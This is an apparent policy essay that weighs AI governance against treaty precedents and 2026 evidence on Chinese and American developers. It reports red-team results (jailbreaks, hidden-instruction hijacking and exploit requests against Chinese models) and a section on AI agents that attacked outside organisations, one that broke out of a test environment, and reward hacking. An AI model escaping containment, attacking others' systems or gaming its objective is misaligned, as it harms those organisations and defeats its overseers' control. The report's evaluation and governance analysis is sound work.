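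The United States persuaded North Korea to stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In a 1994 deal, North Korea froze its plutonium plants and let inspectors monitor them in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two modern reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, but construction of the reactors fell years behind schedule, and North Korea secretly began working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. The deal broke down after the United States confronted North Korea about the enrichment in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

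The NPT allows a member to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Governments still disagree over whether North Korea's exit was valid. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) continues to list the country under the treaty.

Inspectors caught North Korea cheating within months of their arrival, but that didn't stop its weapons programme. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after the 2006 nuclear test. The leadership saw a bomb as a guarantee of survival and valued it more than the fuel oil it was offered. North Korean officials have since pointed to Libya, whose ruler gave up his weapons programmes in 2003 and fell in 2011 after NATO air strikes.

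### Russia's chemical weapons and its last nuclear treaty with the United States

Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the world's largest stockpile, under a 1997 convention that bans them. International inspectors monitored the destruction, which Russia completed in September 2017. Russia gave up little by complying, because the stocks were old, dangerous to store and of doubtful military use, and Western governments helped pay for the work. The United States missed the convention's 2012 deadline and finished destroying its own stockpile in 2023.

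Less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union that Russia had never declared. International inspectors confirmed the chemical's identity, and Britain charged Russian military intelligence officers. In 2020, laboratories found a similar agent in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The United States has also accused Russia of using a choking agent against Ukrainian soldiers. Russia denies all of this, but the evidence suggests that it destroyed tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons in front of inspectors while keeping the ability to make small amounts for assassinations.

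Russia has a better record on New START, a nuclear treaty with the United States. From 2011 the treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side inspected the other's bases, and the two governments exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about weapons movements, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). The US government found in its 2020 compliance report that Russia was fully complying, as the Federation of American Scientists noted. Russia had a reason to comply because the same limits applied to American forces, and Russia could check that the United States was following them.

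Verification under the New START nuclear treaty ended before the treaty's limits did. Inspections stopped during the 2020 pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation over Western support for Ukraine and stopped sharing data, though it promised to respect the limits. The US government called the suspension "legally invalid" and took countermeasures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

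New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep its main limits for another year, but Donald Trump never formally replied, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and said Russia was "grossly" violating it. His administration also objected that it did not include China or limit Russia's large stock of shorter-range nuclear weapons. Russia's foreign minister then said his country would respect the old limits as long as the United States did, according to Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?*. That promise was easy to make because neither side could inspect the other any longer, but it was Washington that had turned down the extension.

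China has refused to join nuclear arms control talks because it has about 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have around 4,000 each. Chinese commentators have a similar objection to a joint pause on AI. Trump said in November 2026 that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether he will cut 2,000 American weapons. The same day, he, Xi Jinping and Putin announced a dialogue on nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement set out no steps towards limits, but that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any talks. This omission is only slight evidence that China's policy has changed.

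### Banned emissions from eastern China

The Montreal Protocol banned the production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, from 2010. Some Chinese foam makers kept using it because it was cheaper than the legal substitutes. The Chinese government had no comparable incentive, because it had already accepted the ban and an international fund had paid it to close its CFC-11 factories.

Outsiders could detect CFC-11 without entering China. In 2018 researchers led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, reported that global emissions had risen when they should have been falling. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan had picked up the gas in passing air. Scientists then used weather data to trace it mainly to Shandong and Hebei provinces, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. A raw material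 for CFC-11 and a by-product had followed a similar pattern, which pointed to new production rather than leaks from old foam.

NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature's 18 February 2021 issue* (2021) gives these estimates, in thousands of tonnes of CFC-11 a year:

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012, before the violation | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017, during it (to 2018 for the world) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
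| 2019, after it | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

CFC-11 emissions from eastern China roughly doubled and then fell by two-thirds. That drop accounts for about 60% of the global fall, give or take 30 percentage points. Nobody has located the source of the rest, because the monitoring network has gaps. The foam made during those years will keep leaking, and probably holds about 75,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in eastern China alone.

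Chinese authorities raided factories after the discovery, and the researchers credit the monitoring with making a response possible. But they think production was already falling during 2017 and 2018, so exposure may not explain the whole decline. The case is still good evidence that China can make its companies comply again with an international rule when the state gains little from breaking it, but weaker evidence of what Beijing would do if its own army were the violator.

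### China's law after the gene-edited babies

He Jiankui created gene-edited twins in 2018, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade implanting edited embryos but set no specific punishment. A court jailed him for three years under a law against practising medicine without a licence. Since March 2021, China's criminal code has made implanting edited or cloned embryos punishable by up to seven years in prison.

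No treaty required China to tighten its law on gene-edited babies. A Council of Europe convention bans inherited changes to human genes, but China has not joined it, and neither have Britain and Germany. China had little to lose, since no important industry or weapon depended on gene-edited babies. Foreign criticism mattered, but so did anger among Chinese scientists, more than 100 of whom condemned the experiment within a day or so of the news.

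The government's checks were poor. Journalists, not regulators, exposed the gene-editing experiment, and another clinic could probably hide one. It is therefore much harder to measure the new law's effect on secret experiments than to see what Beijing wanted to forbid. A serious AI accident inside China might bring a similar response, though the gene-editing law came more than two years after the twins were born.

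### How Russia ended the checks on North Korea

States that refuse a rule can also protect each other. From 2009, a UN panel of experts investigated violations of the sanctions on North Korea. It reported twice a year, and the Security Council renewed its mandate every spring. On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal, while China abstained and the council's other 13 members voted in favour (Associated Press, 2024). The veto ended the panel, although the sanctions are still in force.

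Russia had voted for those sanctions, as *Russia's Veto* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out. Its ambassador now said that the panel added nothing of value and served Western interests. In a joint statement quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea said Russia was violating the sanctions by buying North Korean weapons for the war in Ukraine and wanted to stop the panel from reporting it. The timing supports their explanation, as do three vetoes in 2017 with which Russia ended a UN inquiry that had blamed its ally Syria for chemical attacks.

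The eleven governments behind the estimate of North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts set up a replacement team later in 2024. It has published useful reports, but it has no UN mandate, and North Korea and Russia can dismiss it as a group of opponents. An AI inspectorate that needed the Security Council's approval every year would have the same weakness as the original team. Russia could shut it down with a veto, even if it had no frontier model to protect.

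### What the cases have in common

The table treats Russia's two treaties separately, because their results differ so much. The ratings are judgements.

| Case | Cost of compliance | Ease of detection | Outside pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | High: giving up a secret wartime weapon | Low, with no inspections | Weak until 1990, then strong | Violation for at least 17 years; military sites never opened |
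| North Korea and the NPT | Very high: giving up a guarantee of survival | High for plutonium, lower for uranium | Strong but inconsistent | An eight-year freeze, then exit and a bomb |
| Russia's chemical weapons | Low for old stocks | High for stocks, low for small amounts | Inspections and foreign money | Destroyed the stocks but apparently kept nerve agents |
| New START | Moderate, with equal limits on the United States | High until inspections stopped | Loss of the American limits | Kept the limits while inspections lasted; treaty expired |
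| CFC-11 | Low for the state, higher for foam makers | High, even from abroad | Public exposure | Violation by companies, then a large fall |
| Gene-edited embryos | Low | Low | Criticism at home and abroad | A stricter law; unknown effect on secret work |

States seem more likely to comply with a treaty when they give up little by doing so and when violations are easy to detect, though neither factor alone determined whether they complied. New START limited weapons that Russia considered vital, but Russia complied when it could be sure that the Americans were complying too. North Korea broke its promise even though inspectors could see that it was lying, because nobody was able to impose consequences that outweighed the value of the bomb. This fits the meta-analysis, in which enforcement helped but oversight alone did not.

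Western governments have also rejected or abandoned restrictions they found inconvenient. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect American companies' secrets. In 2018 it left the nuclear deal with Iran while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined.

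These exits give Beijing a reason to ask whether an American promise on AI would outlast the president who made it, though they don't excuse Russian nerve agents or the Soviet programme. The landmine case also supports one part of the objection to Western restraint, since a neighbour's refusal to join the ban eventually drove five democracies to leave it. But that took more than a decade even for Poland, the last of the five to join, and most of the treaty's other members stayed.

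### Which precedent fits AI

Open-weight models are the part of AI that most resembles CFC-11. Anybody can download one and test whether it helps with biological weapons, just as a Korean station can sample air from China without permission. Rules on testing and safeguards would also be a fairly small burden on China. If a Chinese company published a dangerous model despite such rules, foreign researchers could expose it, and Beijing might step in as it did with the foam makers. But people who had already downloaded the model could keep it, so the danger would not fade the way air pollution does once factories close.

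The CFC case also took years to resolve. Emissions rose from 2013, scientists announced the rise in 2018, and emissions were back to their old level in 2019. The extra emissions did limited damage to the ozone layer, but six years is a long time in AI. ChatGPT was only four years old at the end of 2026. An AI violation of that length could end before anyone traced it.

AI inside armies and intelligence agencies is closer to biological weapons. The same staff and equipment can do permitted and forbidden work, as at Biopreparat, and an inspector can't tell which from outside. A small team could also remove a finished model's safeguards without a large building or unusual supplies. The Soviet case suggests a signature without inspections would mean very little. It also gives a reason to be careful about publication, because Leitenberg reports that the Soviet Union apparently acquired and copied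 technical details of biological weapons that American authorities had carelessly published.

Training a frontier model is more like deploying missiles, because it takes large data centres full of chips that can be counted. Whether inspectors could verify a limit on those chips is a technical question, but New START suggests that rivals can accept intrusive checks when both sides face them. Unlike a limit of 1,550 warheads, which means much the same after ten years, a limit on chips would become less restrictive as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, then after four years the same chips could train a model that would have needed 64 times as many at the start.

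None of the earlier technologies had AI's commercial value. CFCs had substitutes, and civilian economies didn't depend on nerve gas. A government that limited frontier AI might give up growth across its whole economy, so compliance could require a larger sacrifice than in any case in the table except perhaps North Korea's. Loss of control has no close precedent either. A Soviet general could expect his biological weapons to stay in storage until he ordered their use, but a state that secretly trained a model it couldn't control might be the first to be harmed by it. If its leaders believed in that danger, they would have a reason to comply even without inspections.

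### What a handful of cases can support

Five cases can't show how often these states cheat. If three of the five count as serious violations by the state (the Soviet biological weapons, North Korea's bomb and Russia's nerve agents), a standard 95% confidence interval would put the true rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%, even if the cases were a random sample. They are not, and a different author could have chosen cases that made any of the three states look better or worse. China's record looks good here partly because its two cases involved companies and a scientist, not its armed forces. It could look worse if the cases included the United States' accusation that China has secretly tested nuclear weapons, which China denies.

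Secret compliance and secret cheating also look alike to outsiders. If a Soviet laboratory director had not defected in 1989, other countries might have believed for several more years that the Soviet Union was complying, however reluctantly, with the Biological Weapons Convention.

The cases can still rule out sweeping claims, because one clear exception is enough to disprove such a claim. Russia kept to New START's limits for years under inspection, so rivals of the West do sometimes keep to burdensome limits. Signing a ban doesn't guarantee that a state will obey it, since Soviet leaders were expanding their biological weapons programme as they signed the treaty banning such weapons.

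The explanation based on how much a state had to give up and how easily others could detect violations is less certain. Most of the rules here that required little sacrifice were also easy for outsiders to check, so it is hard to separate the two influences. New START and North Korea are the only cases that help much, but they come from different countries and decades, and either might have turned out differently under other leaders.

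## What differing rules have done to developers and their models

If restricted work grows in a state outside a rule, that growth can cancel the rule's benefit. An example with invented numbers shows how much of this leakage it would take. Suppose again that two blocs of countries each have an independent 10% chance of a serious AI accident, but now in any one year.

| | Risk in bloc A | Risk in bloc B | Chance of at least one accident |
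|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Only A adopts a rule that halves its risk | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Both adopt the rule | 5% | 5% | 9.75% |
| Only A adopts it, and the risky work moves to B | 5% | 15% | 19.25% |

The last total is only a quarter of a point higher than with no rule at all, and the work has become no more dangerous. The expected number of accidents across the two blocs is still 0.2 a year, but two accidents are now slightly less likely to fall in the same year, so a few more years contain at least one. Relocation does serious harm only if the work becomes riskier when it moves. If the five points of risk that leave A become ten in B, the total rises to 24%.

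A's rule also keeps reducing the total risk until nearly 95% of the risk it removed has reappeared in B, bringing B's risk to about 14.7%. If only a fifth reappears, the total is about 15.5%, and most of the benefit remains. Opponents who claim that a one-sided rule backfires therefore need evidence that dangerous work has moved on a large scale, or that the developers who gain from the rule are much less careful.

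### Tests of Chinese and American models

US government tests have found large safety gaps between models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and American ones. In September 2025 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it ran DeepSeek's published weights on its own computers, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. In simulations, the most secure DeepSeek model was 12 times more likely than the leading American models to obey malicious instructions, such as an order to send phishing emails, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. When the testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek responded to 94% of malicious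 requests and the American models to 8%. One of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is also open-weight, which suggests that openness alone does not explain the gap.

CAISI had a political reason to look for faults. President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for such evaluations, and its report described Chinese models as "adversary AI", according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). But Chinese testers reached a similar conclusion. Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation behind one of China's voluntary safety frameworks, tracked models from 15 developers in the third quarter of 2025. Only OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models consistently scored above 80 on its tests of safeguards, and a fifth of all models scored below 60, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Concordia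 AI's *AI Safety in China #24* notes that a state-linked Chinese think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks.

A newer Chinese model, GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai, did better. It was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The testers chose from 31 publicly known attacks to try to hijack it through instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, but none succeeded. They also sent it 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, and it refused most of them even when they used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

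But when the testers asked it to build working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) without stating a malicious purpose, it refused none of the 10 tasks. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. The biology test scored whether a model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answer was correct, so it can't show how much the model would help somebody make a weapon.

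The comparison is also uneven because CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters on, as the public would use them, but ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers, without any filters Z.ai may apply to its service. This fairly tests what somebody gets by downloading GLM-5.2, but not Z.ai's chatbot, which is the part that Chinese law regulates.

In July, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the cyberattacks in the tests. Because a British institute took part, American bias is a less likely explanation for this result.

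Chinese rules seem to have changed models' answers about politics. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. This fits rules that focus on chatbots' answers to the Chinese public, though training on Chinese text might produce some of the same answers without any rules.

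### Differences between companies

Other evaluators grade the companies rather than the models. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, including testing, published safety policies and whistleblower protection. A score of 4.0 is an A.

| Company | Home | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 |
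| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned, based in Britain | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 |

If Google DeepMind counts as American, the five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is about 2 points, nearly twice the gap between the two national averages, so a company's nationality is a poor guide to its score. Mistral came last although it is based in the EU, which has the strictest law on frontier models. Its score is weak evidence of the law's effect, because the experts used evidence up to 3 June 2026 and the EU began enforcing the law only in August.

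The scores partly reflect how much a company discloses. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and they ranked in the bottom four. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. The institute also campaigns against superintelligence, and several of the experts share its concerns. Those views might make all the grades harsher, but they don't obviously favour American companies over Chinese ones.

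The experts attributed the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), they had praised practices that Chinese law requires, including content labels and incident reports. But none of the three Chinese companies had published a full safety framework. All three received an F for their plans to prevent loss of control and other existential dangers, as did Meta, xAI and Mistral.

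### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

A rule that binds only some developers can delay the spread of a dangerous capability until other developers match it. UK AISI measured that delay for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Researchers gave open and closed models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also let them attack simulated networks. The length of the network test is the hardest part to fake. One network requires a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

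The researchers then looked for the earliest closed model that had performed as well. CAISI compared general ability in a similar way, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the result for DeepSeek.

| Open-weight model | Ability tested | Months behind leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
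| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 |

UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has since narrowed. It considers the result for simulated networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of these networks.

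Public excitement about a new model can make the gap look smaller than it is. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in tasks a model carries out on its own. CAISI compared the two models on a programming benchmark that it kept private, so no developer could have trained on the answers. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

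A lag measured this way also may not predict how soon open models will match the current frontier. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that UK AISI had seen. Three months later, Kimi K3 was still well behind, completing the 32-step attack in one attempt out of 10, while the best closed models completed it in 6 or 7. In 41 tests of exploit-building, the leading models took full control of the target program in about 20, and Kimi K3 in none. By November, though, a Moonshot model had come within a few points of Mythos 5, Anthropic's successor to Mythos Preview, on one important benchmark, according to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*. Moonshot had deliberately left dangerous cyber data out of the model's training.

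A delay of several months is useful if software companies use the restricted model to find and repair flaws before criminals get an equivalent one. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't ban abusive users or watch for attacks, and anyone with the right skills can remove the model's tendency to refuse. Copies are also cheap to run. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

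If every American developer paused for a year while Chinese developers kept their present pace, the Chinese would close the lag in roughly half a year and lead for the rest of the year. Whether they could keep that pace is disputed. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published findings that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Developers can extract them by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Lawfare, an American website on law and security, reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale.

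Both accusers want penalties for Chinese companies, so they have a reason to emphasise copying. But if they are right, an American pause would slow China down too, because Chinese developers would no longer have improved American models to copy. American politicians can't consistently claim both that China depends on American models and that it would race ahead without them. They could claim that China would catch up and then slow down, but that is a weaker reason to oppose a pause.

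The committee also found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use is hard to track. It attributed the models' popularity to their price, the freedom to customise them and their nearly leading performance, so their wide use is not necessarily leakage, in which customers avoid regulated American products. American companies could win back some of those customers with a cheap open-weight model, without any change in safety law.

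### Products that companies withheld

The clearest example in 2026 of a rule that kept an AI model from users came from the US government. On 12 June the Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 only days after releasing it to the public. Foreign customers who lost access could turn to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that Z.ai published on 16 June. Z.ai must have begun training it long before the American order, so the order did not cause its release.

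China has begun to restrict its own exports too. By July, officials were talking with Chinese companies about limits on the most advanced models. The following month, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described an emerging three-level system. Companies could publish basic models freely, would need a security review for frontier models, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

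In October China's commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that "world-leading" language models might also face limits abroad. Chinese developers had changed their products by mid-November, before any ban was in force. Alibaba presented its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

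The proposed ban may not have caused these changes. Alibaba had kept large models closed before, including Qwen3-Max in September 2025, and a company can charge more for a model that customers can't download. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' hacking and biological abilities would soon make real harm possible. Moonshot and Tencent had less to gain commercially from making their models worse at hacking, so government pressure or concern about misuse better explains their conduct.

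These events weaken the claim that China will always publish what Western developers hold back. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* notes that Beijing had allowed the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, partly because free models spread Chinese technology and goodwill. After Kimi K3, Lawfare predicted that Chinese regulators would become stricter once hackers' use of Chinese models embarrassed the party. In October the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. China may therefore limit dangerous open-weight models for its own reasons. After the draft appeared, a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* emphasised that the country had not abandoned open weights altogether.

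Companies have also withheld products from Europe. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the country's privacy regulator objected, then restored it with age checks and clearer privacy notices. Meta did not license the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model to European companies in 2024. Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones until spring 2025. Companies made most of these decisions because of privacy and competition law, as the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025.

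Europeans lost access to some products or got them late, but the companies kept developing the same models elsewhere. This disadvantaged European users, but it wasn't the leakage described in the opening example, because no dangerous work moved to a less careful developer.

### Companies that moved, and companies that threatened to

Developers that have relocated to escape a safety rule are much harder to find. Some Chinese developers have engaged in regulatory arbitrage by renting American chips in foreign data centres, but they were avoiding export controls rather than safety duties. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, probably to keep access to American investors and technology.

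Threats are more common. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI has since signed the EU's code of practice. In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill on frontier models, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so the warning was never tested. California has since passed the lighter SB 53, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still have their headquarters there.

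A developer often gains nothing by moving. A French company that moved to Dubai would still have to meet its EU obligations to sell in France. Developers would have more reason to move if a rule restricted training, since it would apply where the training takes place. No such rule exists yet, so the lack of relocation so far is only weak evidence of how developers would respond to one.

### Promises that companies and governments weakened

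Competition can also lead developers or governments to abandon a restriction at home, even if no one moves abroad. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Some made the promise depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic made the best-known change. Its policy had required it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed this commitment, and the news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor.

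By that account, competition was a large part of the reason. But Anthropic's closest competitors were OpenAI and Google, both American, while the best open-weight Chinese models were several months behind. A law that bound all American developers would have relieved much of the pressure even if China had ignored it. Blaming competition also reflects well on Anthropic, so a developer that simply found its promise too expensive would have reason to give the same explanation.

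Later events show that competition doesn't rule out all restraint. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of general release and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. It also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and OpenAI did the same within days. However, both said they would stop only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, did so at the same time under terms everyone could verify. This is how companies would behave in the assurance game, though a company that expected no agreement could make the same offer without giving anything up.

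The EU's retreat had more than one cause. In July 2025 more than 40 European executives, including the heads of Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act to protect European competitiveness. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed postponing the "high-risk" rules, saying that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. That was true, so a delay might have happened without foreign competition, though the Commission also presented it as part of a programme to reduce the burden on business.

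The postponed rules cover uses such as recruitment, credit and medical devices. The Commission kept the duties on severe risks from general-purpose models and began enforcing them on schedule. If competition with China and the United States had been the main reason for the delay, those duties would have been an obvious candidate for postponement, because they apply to the developers most directly involved in it.

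American politicians and executives refer to China more openly. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to shield developers from state AI laws, citing DeepSeek's progress. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favours a slower pace but argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer from any of them.

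Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks this comes more from anxiety than from evidence. People who believe China is about to win often point to its electricity or its engineers. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian concludes that a measured lead will never feel large enough, so "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation.

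She is right that if people would hold a fear whatever the measurements showed, the fear can't be a response to the measurements. But she understates the measurement of hacking ability. That gap did narrow between 2025 and mid-2026, and officials who worry about cyberattacks have reason to care more about it than about general ability.

Concern about China has also led to restrictions, including the chip controls and the June order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5. American officials therefore cite China to oppose some rules and justify others. The Trump administration has other objections to AI regulation, so it might have resisted most safety laws even if China had no AI industry.

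### The incidents at American developers

The most serious AI accidents that became public in 2026 happened at two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents attacked outside organisations. According to Ding and Anderson, Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at UK AISI but did not try to attack anyone else.

This counts against the assumption that dangerous work is safer in the United States. In the opening example, moving work from bloc A to bloc B makes things worse only if B is less careful. American developers have better safeguards against misuse in most tests, but they also have the most capable agents, and a more capable agent can do more damage if it escapes.

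The public record may still make Chinese companies look safer than they are. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. No US federal law required OpenAI or Anthropic to disclose what had happened either, but both did. Chinese companies' technical papers describe agents that exploited the network access they had, and some that crashed internal systems, but none describes an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or damaged another organisation's systems. A Chinese company might have had such an accident without disclosing it.

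Government rules can also make Chinese companies less open. Z.ai published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, and said all of them were already public. It later removed the list, and now says on its website that future findings will appear in state databases. Foreign software users may therefore learn about a flaw later than they would have from Z.ai.

Different national rules probably explain little about the accidents. The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test at OpenAI, and neither European nor Chinese law reliably covers such tests. American and Chinese developers also face the same technical problem. OpenAI blamed reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task in a way its developer did not intend. In June 2026 researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team called it "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective".

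### Learning from different rules

Nobody yet knows which AI rules work, so governments can learn something by trying different ones. Lancieri describes a trade-off between the drawbacks of fragmentation and the danger of arbitrage. When rules differ, one government's mistake need not spread to the others, a further advantage that his trade-off leaves out.

If the EU and China both use a safety test that misses 40% of dangerous models, the same 40% will get past both regulators. If they use different tests that each miss 40%, and the tests' errors are unrelated, only 16% will get past both. But this protects people only if the same model has to pass both tests, and many American models never go on sale in China.

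Governments can also copy what works elsewhere, such as China's requirement to file before launch or the British and American tests for misuse. The Council on Foreign Relations expects much of AI governance to develop in the institutions that use AI, such as banks and hospitals. Its argument is persuasive for credit decisions and medical diagnosis, where local conditions differ and mistakes mostly stay local. It is less persuasive for a model that can help someone make a pathogen, since one country's failed experiment in regulation could harm all the others.

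Comparisons so far can't isolate the effect of any rule. Chinese developers face different laws from American ones, but they also have fewer advanced chips, publish more of their models and earn less from them. Any of these differences could explain weaker safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's index includes only three Chinese companies, too few for researchers to separate four or five possible causes. Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. China introduced new standards between CAISI's tests of DeepSeek in 2025 and GLM-5.2 in 2026, but developers also learned from each other's published work during that time, and the two models came from different companies.

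Researchers will be able to make a better comparison when New York's and Illinois's laws on frontier models take effect, a year after California's. They will still have trouble finding users whom the new laws don't affect, because a developer normally offers the same model in every state. An extra safety test for New York would also protect people in Texas. Incident counts would mislead as well, because a law that requires more reporting will make accidents seem more frequent. The speed of reporting should be easier to study, because New York's deadline is much shorter than California's. Researchers could take an incident that a company reported to both states and see what New York's officials were able to do with the extra time.

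## Whether an agreement could work without every state

A cap on large training runs could work for some years without Russia or North Korea, but not without China. Russia and North Korea have few advanced chips, and the countries that make them can refuse to supply more. China already has many advanced chips and produces more, so outsiders could check its compliance only with its permission.

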